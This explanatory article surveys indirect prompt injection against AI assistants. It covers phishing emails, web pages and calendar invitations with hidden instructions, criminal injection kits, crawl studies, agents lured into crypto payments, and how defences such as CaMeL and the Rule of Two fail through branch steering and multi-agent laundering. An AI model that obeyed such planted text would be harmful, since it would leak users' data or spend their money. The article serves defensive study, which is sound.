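On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the sample as ordinary-looking internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained text invisible to the recipient.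 If the recipient overlooked the email, this text could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary.

The attack relies on people assuming that an assistant's summary is an independent opinion of the message. Like the fake messages that SafeBreach made Gemini read out, it needs no tool call, so limits on tools and confirmation requests would not stop it. It is also a cautious step for a criminal, because it still depends on a person opening an attachment and uses the assistant only to give the lure a second chance to persuade them.

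Barracuda didn't disclose how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino doesn't report how the company found the emails, or any case of an assistant following their hidden instructions. The sample came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. This is some evidence that the email could reach a mailbox, but not that the hidden instructions worked. Barracuda also described an invoice email with instructions for the assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details, again with no reported loss.

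Barracuda sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) covers a product the company launched in June, when its chief executive argued that email had become a bigger target because both people and AI systems now use it. Barracuda had made a similar claim a year earlier. Its *Threat Spotlight* (IDM, 2025) reported that its analysts had found attacks that hid malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails, but the example was a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. The description fits EchoLeak, which has no known victims. The article also recommended Barracuda's own email protection.

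The October finding may still be true, but all this is a reason to want numbers. Barracuda did give a number for a different technique. According to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026), it reported in July 2026 more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. The padding makes a malicious email look innocent to a filter and contains no instructions for an assistant. Sublime Security, another email security company, found a sports newsletter and an entire romance novel hidden in such emails. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, one of its engineers said he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in a week but added, "We did not see it work."

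Hidden text in an email is weak evidence of an attack on an assistant, and even text that reads like a prompt can be ambiguous. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes an analyst who thought one phishing email strongly suggested prompt injection but couldn't rule out that the text was meant as noise or a false trail.

### Injection tools for sale

Underhill (2026) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing and advertising tools for these attacks. The claim comes from *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post by Proofpoint, another company that sells email security. Proofpoint's researchers found the tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The sellers offered programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions.

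In the invitation example, the event appeared in the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it, as in Nassi and colleagues' attacks. The PDF example got past a different safeguard, VirusTotal, which did not flag the file because it contained only text and no malicious code.

The advertisements don't show that the tools work. Proofpoint says it is debatable whether an assistant would process one of the PDF instructions as intended, because of where the seller's tool put it in the file. A seller can also make money from other criminals' subscriptions even if the tool fails.

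Proofpoint's researchers had not yet seen attackers use hidden email instructions regularly or on a large scale. An IEEE Spectrum article nevertheless claims that emails "increasingly" carry malicious prompts, then gives an example from a Proofpoint executive that explains how such an attack works but not how often attackers try it.

Criminals' interest in prompt injection seems to be growing. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. Injection may account for little of that rise, and discussion of AI in general grew by 45% over the same period. Jailbreaking remained the most popular AI topic.

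### What researchers found on the web

Researchers outside the email companies can't search millions of private mailboxes, but they can search public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for hidden instructions. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

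The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, including many variants of the best-known ones, and searched every page for them. They also ran the phrases through two search services that scan internet-connected machines. The searches produced 31,206 matches. The team accepted matches in page headers, which browsers don't display, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Two reviewers assessed the rest, grouping similar cases, and threw out tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed prompt injection. This left 15,387 injections, about half of all the matches.

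Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the two other services returned only matches. In Common Crawl, the team confirmed injections on 9,676 pages (about eight per million) and 285 hosts (about eleven per million). The table shows the aims of the instructions in the full collection. The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several aims.

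| Aim | Injections | Share of all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Restricting the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replacing the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
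| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption, promotion and data theft as offensive aims, which account for between 58% and 68% of the injections, depending on how much the categories overlap. That share overstates the danger to someone with a connected assistant, because 8,469 of the disruptive instructions only asked for useless output. Site owners wrote most of the injections, and asking for random numbers is an understandable way to annoy a company that copies their pages without permission.

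The groups most dangerous to a user are much smaller. There were 157 attempts to make a system run harmful commands and 13 attempts at data theft, together at most 1.1% of the total. Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted the developer's standing instructions, and only four targeted secrets.

The injections were also repetitive and long-lived. 95% of them came from 54 templates. Of the affected pages the team found in an archive from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection. This looks more like site owners leaving long-term notices for machines than criminals running short campaigns.

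To test 100 of the instructions, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models did so in five of 800. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text can remove the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so the passage looks like any other. Developers who convert pages to plain text should also remove the hidden passages, as Barracuda recommends for email.

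These trials involved no tools or private data, and some of the low rates for the other formats came from models failing to process very long pages. The larger problem is that the search could find only familiar phrasing. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email and Miggo's calendar invitation, which both read like ordinary requests. The study also excludes pages behind a login and pages that show the injection only to AI visitors. It therefore gives a lower limit on the number of injections, and its success rate applies to attacks that developers have had the most practice stopping.

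Google reached a similar conclusion that April from its own scan of Common Crawl, in which Gemini sorted the matches before people checked them. The scan found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions for AI systems to stay away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. The attempts to steal data were cruder than the methods researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase may be from a very small base.

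### Attempts to take money

Some people who plant instructions clearly want to cause losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint searched live websites and found ten injections, including one with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another designed to obtain a secret access key. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

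The security company Zscaler investigated a site that claimed to offer a programming library and told visiting AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four of 26 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, made the payment in Zscaler's isolated test. Zscaler suspects the fee was deliberately kept to a few dollars. Letting agents make small payments without asking is risky because a thief can collect many of them.

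This case is unusual because outsiders could look for victims. Zscaler examined the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet and found some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no sign in the wallet that any agent outside the test had paid the fee. However, the attacker may have other wallets, and Zscaler linked the same person to ten code repositories with similar sites.

### Getting the assistant to read the text

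Planted text has no effect until an assistant retrieves it. Most tests skip retrieval by putting the text straight into the assistant's context or by having the user ask for the message that contains it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents.

Their test system ranked documents by closeness to the user's question and fetched the top five, so a planted text t got into the context for a question q only if

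sim(q, t) > sim(q, d₅)

where sim measures closeness and d₅ is the fifth-closest genuine document. An attack text without special preparation never met this condition. When the researchers added a short passage optimised for the user's question, the system fetched the text almost every time in most of the collections. It was harder to get in where many genuine documents closely matched the question.

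Chang and colleagues then tested the complete attack on a group of cooperating agents based on GPT-4o. When the user asked a general question about a common subject, a single planted email made the agents leak secret keys in about 80% of trials. So an attacker can overcome the retrieval problem, and the researchers found this costs little. But the attacker has to anticipate the question and probably needs a good idea of which retrieval model the target uses, because text optimised for one model often did much worse on another. In one pairing, the retrieval rate was only 10%. Aim's long EchoLeak email was another way around the retrieval problem.

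Hidden instructions are easier to deliver by email or invitation than on the open web. An agent has to find a web page among billions of others, which is why the fake library site was full of search keywords. Someone who sends an email chooses the victim and needs only an address. Many requests to an email assistant also involve no search by subject. If the user asks what has arrived this morning, the assistant fetches the newest messages, whatever they are about. Chang and colleagues call tests based on the "latest email" idealised, which is fair for a large document collection, but asking for the latest email is an ordinary request for an inbox.

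Invitations are even easier to deliver if the calendar adds them automatically. The sender chooses the date, and a question about that day may bring up only a handful of events, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retrieval model. The main obstacle is the mail provider's filter, which a web page doesn't have to pass.

Some other systems also read whatever strangers send them. Proofpoint cites a case from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* in which a scam page contained instructions meant to make an automated advertising reviewer approve it. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that recommended job candidates to recruitment software. Both kinds of system are supposed to read each submission, so whoever writes the instructions doesn't have to find a way to get them retrieved.

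### Is the danger overstated?

There is a reasonable case that the threat from hidden instructions is overstated. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and more than three years later the public record consists mostly of demonstrations, crude attempts and advertisements. The commercial models in the web study ignored nearly all the instructions they encountered. Many of the warnings come from companies that sell protection. These companies compete for attention, and any of them would gain from announcing the first well-documented victim, so the lack of such an announcement is some evidence that successful attacks are rare.

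The other explanation is that attackers have had little reason to try, and that many successful attacks would go unnoticed. Proofpoint suspects that criminals haven't changed their methods because deceiving people still works so well. Google adds that until recently AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attack had succeeded. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work. Criminals do target people who use agents when the method is easy, for example with malicious add-ons. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a sharp rise in these add-ons.

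The lack of valuable targets explains why no payment fraud has been found better than it explains why no data theft has been found. Few people have let an assistant spend their money, but many businesses have given Copilot access to mailboxes and files worth stealing. Poor detection therefore has to explain more of the absence of data theft.

How much poor detection could hide is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each successful attack has a probability d of becoming public, independently of the others. After L successes, the chance that none has become public is

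(1 − d)ᴸ

If each successful attack had a 50% chance of being discovered, the chance that five would all go undiscovered is only 3%. If the chance of discovery were 1%, there would be a 37% chance of discovering none of 100 successful attacks, and still a 5% chance of discovering none of about 300. A lack of known successful attacks could therefore mean that there were almost none or that there were several hundred. These figures assume that each discovery is independent. In practice, one discovery often leads investigators to others, but the conclusion still depends mostly on the chance of discovery.

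Nobody knows what d is. It could be low for data theft, because the owner still has the data, a deceived model can leave the theft out of its answer, and companies may prefer not to disclose it. The value of d is probably higher for fraudulent payments, which show up on a statement. The evidence against widespread fraud is therefore stronger than the evidence against unreported data theft from a few companies.

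Several kinds of data would help to decide between the two explanations:

- **Counts from mailboxes.** A provider could publish how many hostile messages it finds per million delivered, how often an assistant fetched one, and how often an action followed that the user hadn't requested. If assistants fetch many well-written attacks and almost never obey them, the danger is overstated. If they have hardly fetched any, their resistance is still untested.
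- **A measured detection rate.** A company could send harmless test attacks to the assistants of employees who have agreed to take part, and count how many of the successful ones its staff and monitoring notice. That would give an estimate of d.
- **Decoy accounts.** Researchers could connect assistants to mailboxes with fake passwords that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. An alarm would reveal a theft even if the assistant had hidden it. The mailboxes would have to look valuable enough to attract skilled attackers.
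- **Trends by permission.** If a lack of valuable targets has held criminals back, attacks should increase fastest against assistants that can make payments or send files, once many people use them.

The EU's new requirement that manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities may produce some of this evidence, but only if they treat a successful injection as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's developers often don't. Google and Microsoft are better placed than outside researchers to produce the mailbox counts, because each runs both a large email service and the assistant that reads the mail.

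## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived assistant can do

A filter works only as well as its designers anticipate future attacks. Another approach is to assume that a stranger's text will sometimes deceive the model, and to build the assistant so that the deception does little harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, develops this approach in detail and introduces a system called CaMeL.

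### Abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger can write, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an assistant with all three to steal its user's data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Vendors usually fixed the attacks he had collected by blocking the route for sending data out. But users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from different sources, and vendors can't protect them from that. A single tool can also combine all three. For example, a GitHub connector could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

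The trifecta is about theft, so it doesn't cover the attack that made Gemini open a window. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third ability to include changing anything outside the assistant, as well as communicating with the outside. Meta says that until someone can reliably detect injections, an assistant should have at most two of the three abilities in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

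This leaves an email assistant with three options. It can read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The first option fails if a criminal takes over a trusted sender's account, and the second is no use to someone who wants help with their own inbox. The third is the most practical, but it relies on the user reading the draft.

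Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions blindly, and that the rule doesn't stop an injection from putting false information in an answer. The rule also depends on what counts as sensitive. If a home's windows don't count, an assistant that reads invitations and opens windows has only two of the three abilities and so satisfies the rule.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in December 2025, when David C called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he doubts that anyone can fix it in a language model.

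He therefore advises designers to plan for the case in which the attacker controls the assistant's tools directly, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could.

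### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the newer system works.

One model, the planner, receives the user's request but no emails, calendar entries or other retrieved text. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, which language models already write well.

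A second model, the reader, processes the untrusted text, for example to find an address in an email or summarise a document. It has no tools, and its output never goes back to the planner. The output goes into a variable, a named container that the program can use. The planner can therefore write an instruction to send a message to whatever address the variable holds, without seeing the address.

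An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags carry over to anything computed from that value, so an address taken from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call and the tags to a policy, a small piece of code that allows or denies the call.

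Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in Willison's original design, which had no tags. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. Text planted in the notes can't change the plan, but it can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker. With tags, a policy can let the assistant email known addresses and make it ask the user about any others.

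*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, considers a similar case. It shows that an injection can't change a message's subject or body when the planner has written them, but the recipient's address remains untrusted because it came from an email.

CaMeL therefore offers two kinds of protection. A stranger's text can't add a step to the plan, whatever it contains. It also can't send a value anywhere a policy forbids, but this protection is only as good as the policies people have written.

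The separation also benefits privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's device could do it, and the company running the planner would see only the request.

### A calendar entry that asks for an open window

Suppose the user asks for a summary of today's calendar, and a stranger has sent an invitation that tells the assistant to open a window. The planner has seen only the request, so it writes something like this:

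```
events = get_events("today")
summary = reader("Summarise these events", events)
show(summary)
```

The interpreter fetches the events, marks them as untrusted and gives them to the reader. In the worst case, the invitation deceives the reader, which then tries to open the window. But the reader can only return text, which the interpreter stores under the name "summary" and shows to the user. The program has no line that operates a window, so the window stays closed.

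The summary may still be wrong. The model that writes it could leave out a meeting or invent a message from the user's manager, like the fake messages that SafeBreach made Gemini read out. CaMeL can mark the summary as untrusted, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

The same reasoning applies to some of the earlier cases. The attack in Miggo's invitation worked only if the assistant created a calendar event, and a plan for answering a question about the user's schedule would not include that step. A plan for writing an out-of-office reply would not include sending a resignation letter. It is less clear that CaMeL would stop EchoLeak, because the data left through an image in the answer. If the interpreter treats displaying an answer as harmless and the browser then loads the image, the data still gets out. The designers would have to treat loading the image as an action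 too.

A real assistant also has to handle the user's next message. If the user replies "yes, do that", the planner needs the earlier context to resolve "that". If the software supplies the previous summary, the planner also receives the stranger's text, and the separation is lost. Asking the user to restate the request would be safer but less convenient. SafeBreach's second round of attacks on Gemini exploited this kind of short, innocent reply.

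### "Do what the email from my landlord says"

Suppose the user asks the assistant to do what the email from their landlord says. The planner can't write the steps, because they are in an email it isn't allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of such designs, which work poorly when the untrusted data itself specifies the actions.

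The designers could make the assistant useful again by letting the planner read the email, but anyone who could write or forge that email could then control the plan.

The planner could instead prepare for several possibilities. If the email asks for a reply, the assistant drafts one. If it asks for a meter reading, the assistant looks it up, and if it asks the tenant to air the flat before an inspection, the assistant opens the windows. The reader then decides which case applies. The assistant is still guaranteed to perform only planned actions, but this now gives little protection, because the email can trigger any action on the list, including opening the windows.

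Policies can still help by requiring the user's approval for any payment, or by keeping the windows shut while nobody is home. The interpreter could also check that the message came from the landlord's usual address, although that wouldn't help if someone had taken over the account. Even a genuine landlord can ask for something against the tenant's interest. Since the user has told the assistant to obey the email, no tag can distinguish an unwelcome instruction from a welcome one.

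The safest option is to show the user a list of the actions the email seems to request and let them pick. The user then has to make a second request and do much of the work they wanted to hand over.

### Task completion and cost

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. Later tests support this claim on security, but they also show that the assistant completes far fewer tasks with CaMeL.

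In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran AgentDojo on 15 open models. Thirteen had 12 billion parameters or fewer, small enough that they might run on a user's own device. The researchers compared CaMeL with three other designs in which code enforces something the assistant's own model has written, and with CapLite, their own design.

| Defence | What the assistant's model writes and code enforces | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
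|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of the planned tool calls | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, with permissions set by fixed rules | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

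CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, but the assistant completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. Of the 20 attacks that still succeeded, 17 were against one very small model.

Much of the loss came from planners that couldn't write a working program. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of the programs didn't run even after up to ten repair attempts, and with one model the figure was 68%. Larger planners can do better. Within the Gemma-4 family, the share of tasks without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest.

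CapLite avoids programs. Before the assistant reads any outside text, CapLite's planner lists every action that would change something. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object. A user who asks the assistant to email "my dentist" would have to supply or confirm the address. The comparison comes from CapLite's developers, and the test was static.

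*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on stronger models, from tests of groups of agents on professional tasks. When each agent ran CaMeL, task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that better planners lose less, though two models are a small sample. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also co-authored CaMeL.

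A normal assistant can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for the output before any exists. The researchers therefore added a description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time job. That is reasonable for a company with a fixed set of tools, but less so for OpenClaw, which has thousands of add-ons.

*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters and warnings on AgentDojo, because it usually has to generate a whole program, while an ordinary assistant only selects a tool.

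The same experiments show that CaMeL's benefit is hard to measure on newer models. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so CaMeL had nothing to improve. Yet some of Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against that model. The main reason to use CaMeL with such a model is to protect against attacks that aren't in the benchmark, and a benchmark can't measure that protection.

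### Attacks that remain possible

Any plan with conditions gives an attacker some influence. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering" and demonstrated it on an assistant that operates a computer through its screen. Their planner writes a program with many branches, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, the assistant clicked it and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's main guarantee still held, because the click was part of the plan.

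Policies are much less useful for clicks than for email, because code can check an email's recipient, whereas a click is only a position on the screen. The researchers tried having other models check each step, but these couldn't reliably tell fake banners from real ones without blocking much legitimate activity.

Planning is also harder when the assistant works through a screen. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans averaged about five tool calls and four branches, compared with about 41 calls and 40 branches for the screen tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the screen tasks without CaMeL. With CaMeL, it completed 31 of these at the first attempt and 62 within five. The headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance uses the five-attempt figure, so it holds only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt.

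The team also tested Fides, a similar design whose code Microsoft has published. Fides calls the planner again after each step but hides the tools' output from it. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected assistant, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

Information can also leak through a refusal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers a plan that reads Alice's private notes and an outsider's email, has the reader draft a reply based on both, and sends it. Without tags, the outsider's email can make the reader quote the notes in the reply. With tags, the interpreter treats the draft as private because it is based on the notes, and refuses to send it. But an attacker who can see the refused request and its contents can still learn something about the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe in this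 case.

Tags that follow only data can also miss information revealed by the choice of action. For example, a plan might send one standard message if the user is on holiday and another if they are at home. Neither message contains private text, but the recipient learns whether the house is empty.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness that appears when several protected assistants work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated everything in that request as coming from its user, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

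Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the planted text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing a tool's output. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix. The fix matters for products like Gemini, where a central model passes work to specialised components.

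### Commands spoken in a home

Household devices seem well suited to CaMeL, because opening a window or switching on a boiler is a distinct action that code can check. A policy could allow the assistant to open a window only if the user's own request mentions the window. This works for a typed request, but a device with a microphone must first detect whether anyone has made a request.

In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that decision. They acted out and recorded scenes in a home with a television, cameras and a smart speaker, and scored 17 clips. In 14 of them, the correct response was to do nothing, for example because the apparent command came from the television or from people talking to each other. The other three contained two clear commands and a real fall that called for an emergency alert.

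The researchers calculated that simple detectors, which react to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen, would have acted in all 17 clips. Language models with access to images or sound usually failed to act when they should have. Eight of the nine configurations missed all three clips that needed action, and the ninth caught only one. Every configuration missed the fall. They wrongly acted in at most four of the 14 clips that needed no action. A system that never acted would have scored 82%, the same as the best configuration.

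The sample is tiny, the models were fairly small open ones, and the researchers didn't test CaMeL. But the results bear on CaMeL's assumption that the request comes from the user. If the system mistakes a voice on television for the user, the planner will write a plan to obey it, and the interpreter will treat the television's words as trusted. Treating all speech as untrusted would prevent this, but then a real command couldn't start a plan. Safety therefore depends again on a model recognising which words to obey.

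Requests typed on an unlocked phone largely avoid this problem. For emergencies, the user could approve a plan in advance, such as calling a particular relative if a sensor detects a fall. A false signal could then cause an unnecessary call but no other action. Zhang and colleagues also recommend using a physical sensor to detect falls and a language model to filter out false alarms.

### Advice that nobody asked for

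Some assistants offer help without being asked, so CaMeL has no specific request to turn into a plan. Meta admits that agents working in the background are hard to fit into its Rule of Two, because asking a person to approve each step would be disruptive or ineffective. Under CaMeL, such an assistant could work from a standing request, such as looking through the user's notes and suggesting products that would help. Any suggestion it made would then follow the plan, even one that a seller had manipulated.

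*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of manipulation. An assistant running on GPT-5 chose among three products. The seller of one product added text to its own listing, telling the assistant to focus on that product, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next steps. The seller had no information about the user, but the assistant did and used it to make personal arguments for the product.

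The researchers tested this in three environments, with six language models playing the users. Compared with neutral text, the seller's text raised the share of users who chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. The product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of cases it was worse than the alternatives in quality and cost. Real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

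The experiments didn't include CaMeL, but its usual protections would probably do little here because the assistant reads only what it is allowed to read, shows its advice only to the user and takes no action without permission. A confirmation request doesn't help either, since the user knowingly approves the purchase.

Stricter separation might keep untrusted text from steering an assistant's conclusions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out six ways to isolate such text. In one, a separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether a file contains an invoice. A shopping assistant could similarly use one model to extract the price and features from each listing, and a second to compare the results without seeing the sellers' text. A seller could still lie about its own product, but couldn't tell the assistant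 how to argue for it. The assistant would also lose any useful detail that didn't fit the extracted fields.

### Would people still want such an assistant?

*Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that designs like CaMeL "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice". People want to hand over tasks they haven't thought through, and the next step often depends on something the assistant has to read first. The landlord's email is an ordinary example. If the assistant has to ask about every such email, many users will stop using it or turn the protection off.

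A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 34.5 percentage points for ordinary tasks and by 23.0 points for tasks under attack, while the attack success rate fell by 16.5 points. If a share f of tasks contains an attack, CaMeL is worth using when a successful attack does more than

[(1 − f) × 34.5 + f × 23.0] / (f × 16.5)

times as much harm as a completed task does good. If one task in ten contains an attack, the threshold is about 20. If one in a thousand does, it is about 2,100. For tasks that each save the user five minutes, that is equivalent to about 175 hours of work. An emptied bank account could easily be that bad, but an unwanted calendar entry wouldn't be.

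These figures are for mostly small models. A planner that lost only 13 points would lower the second threshold to about 800 if attacks succeeded equally often. But stronger models also resist more attacks without CaMeL, which raises the threshold again. The calculation supports strict separation for payments, confidential files and door locks, and lighter protection where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

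Defenders of the design can also reply that many tasks need less flexibility than they seem to. Foerster and colleagues found that a planner could often prepare in advance for the likely situations in screen tasks, which they had expected to require constant observation. They expect the losses to shrink as planners improve. That seems right for tasks with predictable steps, but it doesn't help when the user has deliberately left the choice of steps to someone else's email, since even a perfect planner can't predict what the email says. How much CaMeL would reduce an assistant's usefulness in the long run therefore depends on how many everyday requests are like the landlord example, which benchmark scores don't measure.

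CaMeL also needs someone to write its security policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this as one of its main limitations, along with the risk that users who are asked too many questions will approve everything. Willison is uneasy about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies, and hopes for good default settings and a clear interface. Vendors could supply defaults for common actions, but some policies depend on things only the user knows, such as which relatives may receive a medical letter.

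Catching violations earlier could make strict policies less annoying. CaMeL checks each action just before performing it, so a plan may fail at its last step after the assistant has done everything else. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the entire plan before any of it runs. If it finds a possible violation, it shows the planner how the violation would occur and requests a corrected plan. It makes cautious assumptions about repeated steps, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. CaMeL still has to check rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, as the plan runs.
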